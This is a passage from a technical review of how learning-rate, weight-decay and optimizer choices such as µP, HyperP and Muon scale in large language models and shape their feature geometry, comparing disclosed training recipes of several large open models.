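To keep σ_max constant, the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, η/λ, must be proportional to m^(−1.5). µP already makes η proportional to 1/m, so λ must be proportional to √m. Embeddings and other weights with only one dimension that grows with width keep a constant learning rate and get no weight decay. With this rule, the best learning rate and weight decay at the smallest width remained the best at the other widths.

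The exponent 0.75 is empirical. It would be 0.5 for a matrix of independent random entries and 1 for a matrix whose rows all point along a single direction. Trained matrices apparently lie halfway between. A small network given random inputs and random gradients showed the same exponent, which suggests that it comes from the architecture and optimizer rather than from language data.

The table compares three ways to set λ when a model becomes ten times wider and µP divides the learning rate of its matrices by ten. The update and weight sizes come from the equilibrium formulas, and the last column uses the measured exponent.

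| Rule for λ | λ | Relative update, √(2ηλ) | Typical weight, √(η/2λ) | Largest singular value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | × 1 | ÷ 3.2 | ÷ 3.2 | × 1.8 |
| Proportional to √m (Fan and colleagues) | × 3.2 | ÷ 1.8 | ÷ 5.6 | × 1 |
| Proportional to m (independent decay) | × 10 | × 1 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 1.8 |

If the narrow model uses η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, the wide one uses η = 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, 0.32 or 1.0, depending on the rule. No rule keeps both the relative updates and the singular values constant. The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the table suggests, since Fan and colleagues also found that many pairs of η and λ reached almost the same loss as long as a higher λ came with a lower η.

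Both studies trained every width for the same number of steps. Large models usually train for longer, which calls for less decay per step. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu et al. scaled models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, increased the data along with model size, and found that a decay per step proportional to 1/m was nearly optimal. With µP's learning rates for AdamW, this corresponds to the first row of the table. The longer runs may explain why this result differs from those of the other two studies.

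### A constant norm at the output

One can also look for what well-tuned runs have in common instead of deriving a rule from theory. Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, did this with more than two thousand runs and found a common value in the unembedding matrix. They trained without weight decay, using Scion, an optimizer that gives each layer's update a fixed size in a norm chosen for that layer. Their models ranged from 69 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 138 billion tokens.

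The norm they tracked is √m times the length of the longest row of the unembedding matrix. Because the final vector in these models has length √m after normalisation, this norm equals the highest score any token could receive. For each amount of data, they searched for the best combination of learning rate and batch size, and the best run always ended with a norm near 2⁷, or 128. The best value of the norm stayed near 2^7.4 in models up to 12 times wider or 32 times deeper.

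For any batch size, some learning rate produced the right norm, 128, but only one of these combinations gave the lowest loss for a given amount of data, D. The best learning rate fell as D^(−0.28) and the best batch size rose as D^0.45.

If the norm stays constant, the longest row has to shrink as 1/√m, by a factor of 3.5 in a model 12 times wider. A constant norm suggests that tuning for loss fixes the scale of the token vectors, so laboratories with different training recipes could end up with vectors of similar length. But the norm is weak evidence of how the tokens share the space, because a matrix whose rows all point in one direction can have the same norm as one whose rows are spread out.

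### When a fixed norm replaces weight decay

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (Ren, Liu et al., 2026) introduced HyperP (Hypersphere Parameterization), which sets the norms directly. After every step, the optimizer rescales each hidden matrix and the unembedding matrix so that the sum of its squared entries returns to its initial value. It also rescales the update G to the same norm as the weights W, so the learning rate η is exactly the size of a step relative to W and needs no factor of 1/m.

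Ren and colleagues proved that weight decay has no first-order effect in this scheme. The reason is visible in a single step:

(1 − ηλ)W − ηG = (1 − ηλ) [W − ηG/(1 − ηλ)]

The rescaling cancels the factor in front of the bracket, so decay's only remaining effect is to make the step slightly larger, by 0.1% for η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. In a test on a 208-million-parameter model, the fixed-norm version of Muon reached a loss of 2.475 without decay, against 2.479 for ordinary Muon with the best decay tested. The learning rate tuned at this size also worked for models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. At the largest compute budget, ordinary Muon would have needed 1.58 times as much to reach the same loss.

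Even with a fixed norm, features are still subject to the effects of weight decay, because the rescaling shrinks the old weights too. If G is perpendicular to W, the step multiplies the matrix's norm by √(1 + η²), and the rescaling then multiplies every weight by about 1 − η²/2. With η = 0.01, this equals an AdamW decay of ηλ = 0.00005. Successive updates usually overlap, which makes the weights shrink faster than this. So a component that the gradient doesn't renew, such as the direction shared by all tokens in the unembedding matrix, should still fade, at a rate that depends on the learning rate but no longer on λ.

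A fixed norm could also preserve the pressure to drop rare features, because it fixes the total squared length that the features share. The simplified toy calculation from the section on feature packing has ten features of frequency 0.01 and ten of frequency 0.001, none of which overlap. Without a constraint, all twenty have a squared length of 1. If the squared lengths must add up to 12, the error is lowest when the common features have 0.93 each and the rare ones 0.27. With a total of 9, the common features get 0.9 each and the rare ones disappear. With a total of 25, every vector becomes longer than 1, as under negative weight decay. A fixed norm can thus act like positive or negative weight decay depending on its value, which HyperP takes from the random initial weights.

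This argument applies to the unembedding matrix, but not to a matrix that feeds directly into normalisation, because the norm of such a matrix makes no difference. In attention, weight decay can remove weak directions because it keeps lowering the sum of the singular values of the query-key product. Fixed norms only cap that sum at the product of the two matrices' norms. Attention should therefore lose less rank with a fixed norm than with strong decay. An experiment could vary the fixed norm and the learning rate separately and measure the features.

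Ren and colleagues measured one property that matters for SAEs, the share of extreme entries in the outputs of the attention and expert blocks. An entry counted as extreme if it was more than five standard deviations from the token's average. This share fell as MoE models grew from 913 million to 13.3 billion parameters. However, SAEs are often applied to the residual stream instead, which adds up these outputs over many layers and can develop outliers of its own.

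### Adding layers

Depth causes a similar problem to width, since every layer adds its output to the residual stream. A common remedy is to multiply each layer's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The sum of L unrelated outputs then stays the same size as L grows. But one training step changes all the layers at once, and in the worst case the changes point the same way and add up to L × η/√L = η√L, where η is the learning rate. To keep this total from growing with depth, the learning rate has to fall as 1/√L, and Ren and colleagues proved that this is still necessary after fixing the norms.

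Their sweeps from 8 to 24 layers agree with the theory, although width grew along with depth. The best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 without the depth rule but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with it. Filatov and colleagues, however, found that the best norm carried over to models 32 times deeper without scaling the layers' outputs. They suspect this is because they normalise the input to every linear layer. Rules for depth seem to depend more on the architecture than rules for width do. Some teams avoid the issue by giving the proxy as many layers as the full model.

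### Mixture-of-experts models

An MoE model can grow by getting wider, adding experts, enlarging them or using more of them per token. The original µP covers only width. *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) extended its theory to MoE models and found that the best learning rate transferred across sizes. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* added rules for depth and for the number and size of experts, with the fraction of active experts held fixed. It also found that MoE models are more sensitive than dense models to the constant multipliers that the theory does not specify, and that choosing them badly can make training unstable.

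The largest application described in detail is a model from the Korean company Kakao with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, first tested µP with the Muon optimizer on models from 0.6 to 30.7 billion parameters. As the width grew eightfold, they raised the number of experts from 16 to 128 and kept the size of each expert's inner layer and the number of active experts fixed. The matrix that leads out of an expert's inner layer therefore has a fixed number of inputs, so its learning rate does not need to be reduced as the model widens. The best learning rate was the same at all four widths under µP but shifted under standard parametrization. These runs used only 1.3 billion tokens each, which keeps them within the early period of training when Kosson and colleagues would expect µP to work. In a second comparison,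 between models of 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, the best learning rates still matched after 100 billion tokens.

Kim and colleagues then had to account for the length of the full run, 10 trillion tokens. They trained a proxy a quarter as wide as the final model for about 500 billion tokens at five learning rates. Every 10 billion tokens, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a straight line to these best rates on logarithmic axes and extended it to 10 trillion tokens, which gave a learning rate of 0.000385. The final model trained without loss spikes and did well on benchmarks. The proxy runs used only about 1% as much compute as the final model.

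The line fits well, with an R² of 0.95, but the points cover only 255 to 502 billion tokens, and the prediction lies 20 times beyond that range. The points also come from successive checkpoints of the same five runs, so they aren't independent. Smooth training doesn't prove the learning rate was optimal, since a rate that was too low would usually also give a smooth curve. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this at full scale. They also can't separate the effect of width from that of having more experts, because both grew together.

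Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, argue against transferring learning rates through µP. They kept standard parametrization, trained MoE models from 550 million to 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates, and fitted the best rate directly:

η_best ∝ N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35)

They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with this formula and once with settings transferred from a 2-billion-parameter proxy by an extended µP. The formula's learning rate gave better benchmark results at both sizes. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with the transferred settings on the knowledge test MMLU, and 42.8% and 40.6% respectively on its Chinese counterpart.

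Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that newer architectures have already solved part of the problem. Most current models normalise queries and keys before computing attention scores. With this step, attention scores in standard parametrization didn't blow up as width grew. When the researchers left this step out of the calculation, the instability that µP was designed to prevent reappeared. Separate learning rates for the embeddings, the router, the hidden matrices and the output brought almost no gain.

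However, this comparison may have handicapped µP. Zhou and colleagues describe changing λ in proportion to the learning rate, which could mean that λ fell as the model got wider. Both Kosson and colleagues and Fan and colleagues recommend the opposite. Kim and colleagues showed that the best learning rate transfers but didn't compare the result with a direct fit, so their findings don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues.

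For feature geometry, the most important difference between the two approaches is the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. If a model gets ten times the parameters but keeps the same shape, the direct fit lowers every learning rate by 40%. µP lowers the rate for the hidden matrices by 54% and doesn't change the rate for the unembedding matrix. With AdamW and the same λ, the equilibrium formula implies that the unembedding weights would be about 23% smaller under the direct fit than under µP. The token vectors of two models of the same size could therefore be under different pressure only because their engineers chose the learning rate differently.

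## Settings disclosed for the largest models

The scaling rules in the last two sections come mostly from models with at most a few billion parameters. Companies have published enough about some much larger models to compare their settings with those rules. Weight decay varies least among these settings. Four of the five models in the table below use 0.1, and the hyperparameter list for the fifth gives no value.

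### Five published recipes

DeepSeek (2026) describes two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Arcee AI. Apte lists the main settings of GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. All five are MoE models trained with Muon on most of their matrices. A dash means the source lists no value for that setting.

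| Setting | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | Trinity Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion | 1.04 trillion | 355 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 22 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00027 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 | 0.0008 (Muon), 0.0002 (AdamW) |
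| Final learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000027 | 0.00002 | 0.000025 | 0.00008 (Muon), 0.00002 (AdamW) |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Exempt from decay | None stated | None stated | None stated | – | – |
| Largest batch, in tokens | 94 million | 76 million | 67 million | – | 134 million |

The learning rates differ less in effect than in nominal value, because the companies scale Muon's updates differently. DeepSeek rescales each update so that its entries have a typical size of 0.18, and Moonshot uses 0.2, which lets both companies keep learning rates they would use with AdamW. Arcee doesn't rescale in this way. In a square matrix of Trinity Large's width, 3,072, the entries of an unscaled Muon update have a typical size of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. One step at Trinity's peak rate therefore changes a weight by about 0.000014, less than half the 0.000036 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although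 Trinity's nominal rate is four times higher.

The most useful disclosure for studying the geometry of features is how DeepSeek trains the unembedding matrix. DeepSeek uses AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 for this matrix, the embeddings and the scale factors in the normalisation layers. The unembedding matrix of these two models is therefore under the kind of pressure that the toy experiments studied.

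The companies explain little about how they chose the values. DeepSeek reused its AdamW settings for Muon. The Kimi Team lists a learning rate, decay and batch size without deriving them. When a matrix has more outputs than inputs, Sirovatka and colleagues multiply Muon's learning rate by the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, and they report that the best rate then stays the same as width grows. They used a rate of 0.001 for two smaller models with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and 0.0008 for Trinity Large. After 4.9 trillion tokens, they raised Trinity Large's batch size from 101 million to 134 million tokens to increase throughput. If they left the other settings unchanged, each update then influenced the weights for about a third more tokens.

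Microsoft seems to have chosen its settings more systematically. According to *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), the company tuned MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, by training smaller models with a grid of values for η and ηλ. It then fitted the best combination as a function of model size and tokens per active parameter. This fit determined the weight decay, unlike in the other recipes.

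The comparison covers only size and data for two other large models. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1, which has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Lockwood puts its pretraining at 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Diogenes's overview of Moonshot's 47-page report, *Kimi K3*, names a new version of the Muon optimizer, Per-Head Muon, but gives no learning rate, decay or batch size. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites other 2026 reports on Nemotron 3 Ultra, MiMo-V2.6 and Motif 3, so the table covers only a sample of the models.

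### The timescale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Muon applies weight decay in the same way as AdamW, so B/(ηλD) again gives the memory as a share of the run. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its peak learning rate,

1/(ηλ) = 1/(0.0002 × 0.1) = 50,000 steps

50,000 steps × 94.4 million tokens = 4.72 trillion tokens

4.72 trillion / 33 trillion = 0.143

The memory covers about 14% of the run. This figure is approximate because DeepSeek started with smaller batches and ended with a learning rate ten times lower. At that final rate the memory is 500,000 steps, longer than the whole run of about 350,000, so the last stretch of training erases very little.

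The next table repeats the calculation for the two other models for which all the necessary figures are available. It compares the results with the best timescale under the power law of Bergsma and colleagues, calculated first with all parameters and then with only the active ones.

| Quantity | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per active parameter | 670 | 2,460 | 480 |
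| Tokens per total parameter | 21 | 113 | 15 |
| Training steps | 350,000 | 424,000 | 231,000 |
| Memory in steps | 50,000 | 37,000 | 50,000 |
| Timescale (share of run) | 14% | 8.7% | 22% |
| Best timescale, total parameters | 22% | 9.0% | 26% |
| Best timescale, active parameters | 3.5% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| λ needed to match, total parameters | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| λ needed to match, active parameters | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

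The agreement is surprisingly good with total parameters, and almost exact for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With active parameters, all three models have a memory four to five times too long. All three use the customary decay of λ = 0.1 and similar learning rates, so their timescales differ mainly because they took different numbers of steps. The agreement therefore doesn't show that total parameters are the right count, or that the companies followed a law of this kind.

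The learning-rate schedules also differ. Bergsma and colleagues lowered the rate linearly to zero, so its average was half the peak. Moonshot held it constant for 10 trillion tokens and lowered it over the remaining 5.5 trillion, for an average of about 84% of the peak. At the same peak settings, Kimi K2's schedule applies 1.7 times as much total decay. A linear schedule with that much decay would have a timescale of 13% instead of 22%. A timescale of 13% is half the best value for total parameters but still three times the best value for active parameters.

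It isn't clear, however, that total decay is the right quantity to match. Xin tested this on very small MoE models by comparing constant decay with the scaled version that Apte studied, in which decay weakens as the learning rate falls. If total decay determines the optimum, scaled decay should need a larger ηλ to make up for the weaker decay late in training. Under a cosine schedule, the predicted ratio was 1.36 and the measured ratio was 1.41, with an uncertainty range from 0.88 to 2.25. Under a schedule that stays constant and then falls, as Moonshot's did, the predicted ratio was 1.05 but the measured ratio was 0.29, and Xin has no explanation for the difference.

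### Why the batches are so large

The fit by Bergsma and colleagues gives a lowest-loss batch size of about 9.5 million tokens for training on 33 trillion tokens, and Schaipp's fit gives about 30 million. DeepSeek used 94 million. An older DeepSeek fit would give around 170 million.

Large batches save time because more chips can work on each step. DeepSeek stayed below the critical batch size, which is about 130 million tokens for this run by Bergsma and colleagues' formula. By the same formula, it used about 1.7 times the minimum amount of data. Both estimates are long extrapolations from AdamW runs on much smaller models, and Sirovatka and colleagues say that Muon tolerates larger batches than AdamW.

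The timescale depends heavily on batch size. With the same η and λ but a batch of 9.5 million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's timescale would be only 1.4% of its run. A λ of 0.1 is therefore moderate here partly because the batch is so large. With much smaller batches, the same λ would be strong decay.

### Does the customary value cost anything?

Xin's experiments give some idea of how much an unsuitable decay can raise the loss. They start from Microsoft's fitted law and cover models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, each trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. In the smallest model, the best ηλ for constant decay was about a fifth of what the law predicted, and using the predicted value raised the loss by at least 0.031 bits per byte. In the largest model, an ηλ 1.3 times too high raised it by 0.0014 bits per byte.

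A mismatch of a factor of 1.5, the largest in the table when counting total parameters, would therefore probably do little harm, but a factor of four or five might do more. The comparison is loose because Xin's models had too much decay, while the large models have too little if active parameters are the right measure.

In the same experiments, Xin, like Apte, found that scaled decay had a large advantage over constant decay when both used the same settings, equivalent to 1.52 times as much compute. When Xin tuned ηλ separately for each method, the advantage fell to 1.03 times. Most of the apparent benefit had come from setting constant decay too high. The remaining advantage was consistent across four repeated runs and grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte over the three model sizes. The two larger sizes had only one run per setting, and some of the best values lay just outside the tested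 range.

The choice between the two kinds of decay matters for interpretability because they leave weights of very different sizes. If models trained with either kind predict text about equally well once the decay is tuned, a laboratory could choose partly by how readable the features are.

### Weak or strong decay?

A weight decay (λ) of 0.1 was the middle value in Kulkarni and colleagues' sweep of small language models. As a share of the training run, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weight-decay timescale is closest to that of the weakest decay in their largest model. If the timescale matters more than λ, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unembedding matrix might have a low effective rank and a strong direction shared by all tokens. Their learning-rate results suggest that λ is the better guide, in which case the closest comparison is with their models trained at the middle value.

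The comparison suggests the opposite for attention matrices. By timescale, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 belong with the strongly decayed models of Han and colleagues. Strong decay lowered the rank of the query-key matrix in those models, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 may have lost some of their weaker attention directions.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of these models, so anyone with enough computer memory could compute the singular values and check both predictions. The result for the attention matrices would also reflect the use of Muon, which treats singular directions differently from AdamW, the optimizer Han and colleagues used. The unembedding matrix of DeepSeek-V4 is a better test because DeepSeek trained it with AdamW.

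The question remains open for Trinity Large because its decay value is missing. If the value were 0.1, the matrices trained with Muon would have a memory of about 10% of the run and those trained with AdamW about 39%, because their learning rates differ. The token vectors would then average over about four times as much text as the layers between them.

### Limits on attention scores

Weight decay is only one of the restraints on weights in these models. Attention scores can grow very large in big models, especially those trained with Muon, and large scores can make training unstable. In a Kimi Team test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the highest score exceeded 1,000.

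Kimi K2 was trained with QK-Clip, which limits attention scores. Attention consists of many units called heads, each with its own query and key matrices. After every step, the optimizer records the highest score S that each head produced. If S is above 100, it scales down the head's query and key weights so that all of the head's scores are multiplied by 100/S. For a head that reached 400, the factor is 1/4, normally achieved by halving the weights in both matrices. The highest score in Kimi K2 stayed at the limit of 100 for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell to a normal range by itself.

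QK-Clip shrinks every singular value of a head's query-key product by the same factor, so the weak directions keep their strength relative to the others, whereas weight decay can remove them. Clipped heads should still attend less sharply than they would have without clipping, which matters when comparing heads.

DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity Large normalise the queries and keys instead, before taking their dot product. Ignoring any learned scale factors, this gives each query and key a length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the head. The attention score is the dot product divided by √d, so it can't exceed √d, which is 11.3 for Trinity's heads and 22.6 for DeepSeek's. Moonshot couldn't use this method because its form of attention never computes the full keys during inference.

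When a model normalises its queries and keys, weight decay on the query and key matrices mainly changes how fast they learn. That doesn't necessarily protect the weak directions, since the OLMo-2 models in which Han and colleagues saw the rank fall also use this normalisation.

### Limits on activations

Other measures act on activations, the input to an SAE. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in the loss always came with extreme values in the expert blocks. Each expert computes two vectors, passes one (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two entry by entry. DeepSeek caps the gate at 10 and keeps the entries of the other vector between −10 and 10, so each product stays between about −100 and 100. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* shows that Kimi K3 limits values more smoothly, with an activation function that follows the usual one for small inputs and levels off for large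 ones.

These caps should reduce the outliers that distort geometric measurements inside the experts. They don't directly limit the residual stream, where the outputs of many layers add up. They also limit each neuron's output, so a neuron may give the same output when a feature is strong as when it is extremely strong.

Trinity Large normalises both the input to each attention or expert block and the output that the block adds to the residual stream. The scale of the output normalisation starts at 1/√60, or about 0.13, where 60 is the number of layers. Only the learned scale factors determine how much a block contributes to the stream, so weight decay on the block's matrices can't change that amount, whereas it can in the Llama 3 design.

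DeepSeek-V4's residual stream has four parallel vectors, which can hold different values, in place of the usual one. Before each layer's output is added, a small matrix mixes the four. Its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1, so each new vector is a weighted average of the old ones. For example, if the four vectors have the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 at some position, mixing them equally gives 2 in all four. DeepSeek chose this constraint because the mixing can then spread a large value but never amplify it.

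With four copies of the stream, one could train an SAE on each copy, on all four together, or on the combination that the next layer reads. This choice didn't arise in the small-scale experiments. A feature might have a clear direction in the combined vector but be spread thinly across the copies. The width m in the formulas for overlap is also ambiguous, since the stream has four times as many dimensions as any layer's input.

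### What is known about closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable settings for their leading models. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues collected indirect signs that OpenAI, xAI and Meta use methods similar to µP. Sirovatka and colleagues note that xAI's published Grok-1 and Grok-2 models multiply the embeddings by √m. Trinity does the same, starting from embedding entries of about 0.5/√m, so the product has the same size at every width, as in µP. But the original 2017 transformer and Google's first two generations of Gemma models also multiplied their embeddings by √m. The multiplier doesn't reveal the learning rates, which are the core of µP, and none of these signs reveals a weight decay.

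Even a reliable account of how these companies trained their models in 2025 might be out of date. OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) reports how well its base models predict unseen code from the company, measured as loss. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. METR's "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) uses the same record to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

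More compute alone would therefore be an unlikely explanation, and OpenAI has probably changed how it trains. The change could be in the data, the architecture, the optimizer or its settings. Training on more code would also help on this test. Only some of these changes would affect the geometry of features, and the loss figures can't distinguish between them.

Microsoft's disclosures may be the best public evidence of how current closed models are trained. Its chief of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base is apparently the same model as MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft trained with Muon for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the rest, tuning the learning rate and weight decay jointly. So at least one company near the frontier uses the same optimizers as the open models but no longer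 uses a customary weight decay. If other companies have done the same, the value of 0.1 in the open reports is a poor guess for theirs.

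## What the switch from Adam to Muon does to representations

Most experiments on training settings and features used AdamW, whereas the companies behind the large open models trained most of those models' weight matrices with Muon. An optimizer determines how far a weight matrix moves in each direction at every step, so the switch could affect which features a network stores. In small models, Muon spreads activations over more directions than Adam does and helps with rare facts. But in some tests, larger models trained with Muon are more easily disturbed than those trained with AdamW.

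### How Muon computes an update

Adam scales the update of each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients G into a momentum matrix,

M ← βM + (1 − β)G

which covers roughly the last 20 steps if β = 0.95. It then writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the singular directions and Σ their strengths, and drops Σ. The update UVᵀ has the same directions as M, all with strength 1.

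Suppose M has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). Its singular values are 10, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and 1, for the direction (1, −1)/√2.

| Rule | Rows of the update | Singular values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | (5.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5.5) | 10 and 1 |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

On its first step Adam keeps only the sign of each entry, which here removes the weak direction from the update. If we rotate the coordinates so that the two directions lie along the axes, M has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and Adam's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as Muon's. So Adam's treatment of a weak direction, unlike Muon's, depends on the coordinates.

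Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with the Newton–Schulz iteration. As Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, describe it, the optimizer first divides M by the root of its summed squared entries, which brings every singular value between 0 and 1. It then repeatedly applies a polynomial such as

p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

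to the singular values. This takes only matrix multiplications, because MMᵀM has the same singular directions as M and the cubes of its singular values. In the example, the singular values start at 0.995 and 0.0995. The larger one stays near 1, and the smaller one goes through 0.198, 0.384, 0.687 and 0.964 to 1.000 in five rounds. A value very close to zero only doubles in each round, so anything that starts below 0.003 is still below 0.1 at the end.

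For large models, engineers add weight decay and a scale factor s:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηs UVᵀ

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit both additions to Liu et al. (2025), a different team from the one that built the toy model of weight decay. Moonshot uses a typical size of 0.2 for the update's entries, which requires s = 0.2√n, where n is the longer side of the matrix.

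Each step adds at most ηs to the largest singular value and removes a fraction ηλ of it, so no singular value can stay above s/λ. A direction with a weak but consistent gradient gets as large an update as any other, so it can also grow towards this cap. In the toy calculation on weight decay, rare features disappeared because their benefit shrank with their frequency and the penalty from decay didn't. That argument is weaker under Muon, as long as the rare feature's gradient stands out from the noise in the momentum. Large batches should help, since a feature that occurs once per million tokens appears about 94 times in each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches.

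Models trained with Muon usually still use AdamW for the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the scale factors of the normalisation layers. One reason is speed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that orthogonalising the embeddings as well cut training throughput by a further 6%. Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments on the unembedding matrix therefore still concern the optimizer normally used for that matrix, although its inputs now come from layers trained with Muon.

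### Why Adam favours individual dimensions

In many transformers, a few dimensions of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest. Researchers call them outlier features, though each is a single coordinate and need not represent a concept. They are puzzling because one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the model computes, so no coordinate should be special. If some coordinates are special anyway, the model has a privileged basis.

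Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested for this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* using kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation would follow a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. In their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was much higher, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280. After a random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

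They then eliminated possible causes. Giving the normalisation layers a single scale factor, so that they treated all coordinates alike, did not remove the outliers. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, which made rounding errors an unlikely cause. In another model, a fixed random rotation separated the coordinates of the residual stream from those in which the layers computed, and outliers appeared only in the layers' coordinates. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, whose separate scaling of each weight depends on the coordinates, as in the two-by-two example.

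Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, but SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

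He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, looked for optimizers that avoid outliers without being so slow. Their version of kurtosis compares the typical sizes of the dimensions. It ranges from 1, when all are equal, to the number of dimensions, when one dominates. In a 125-million-parameter model, it was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in a rotated coordinate system derived from the gradients. Lower learning rates also reduced the outliers.

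The paper's abstract mentions scales of up to 7 billion parameters, but the runs at 1.2 and 7 billion all used AdamW and varied the architecture rather than the optimizer. At 7 billion, the standard design's average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600 within 6 billion tokens, while that of a design without the usual normalisation layers stayed below 10. These runs show that architecture can prevent outliers at that size, but they don't test whether a different optimizer can.

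### Outliers in models trained with Muon

Park and colleagues ran the missing test with Muon on models of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Hidden matrices | Embeddings | Change to the architecture | Excess kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | Adam | None | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | None | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | None | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Extra trained matrices next to the embeddings and the unembedding | 703.23 |
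| Muon | Adam | One scale factor per normalisation layer | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Both | 0.04 |

Using Muon for the hidden matrices and Adam for the embeddings, as is usual, removed only 13% of the excess kurtosis. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly warns against crediting the final excess kurtosis of 0.04 to the optimizer. But the change to normalisation probably wouldn't have been enough either, since Elhage and colleagues and He and colleagues made similar changes to models trained with Adam, and outliers remained. Outliers seem to disappear only when neither the optimizer nor the architecture singles out coordinates. With all the changes in place, Park and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens, and it had no outliers.

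*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compares six optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained with Muon consistently had the smallest ratio between the largest and the median entry of an activation, while those trained with Shampoo, a close relative of SOAP, had the largest. This conflicts with the findings of He and colleagues, perhaps because Vlassis and colleagues measured near the output, where He and colleagues rarely saw the most extreme outliers.

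Kurtosis is also only a partial guide to how well an SAE would work. Rotating an activation with one huge coordinate brings its kurtosis down to about 3, but the same direction still carries the same share of the variance. An SAE's loss doesn't change under such a rotation, so the direction would take up as much of its capacity as before. A model trained with Muon could therefore have no outlier coordinates and still have a dominant direction. Researchers have to look at the spectrum of the activations to find one.

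### Flatter weights and rare facts

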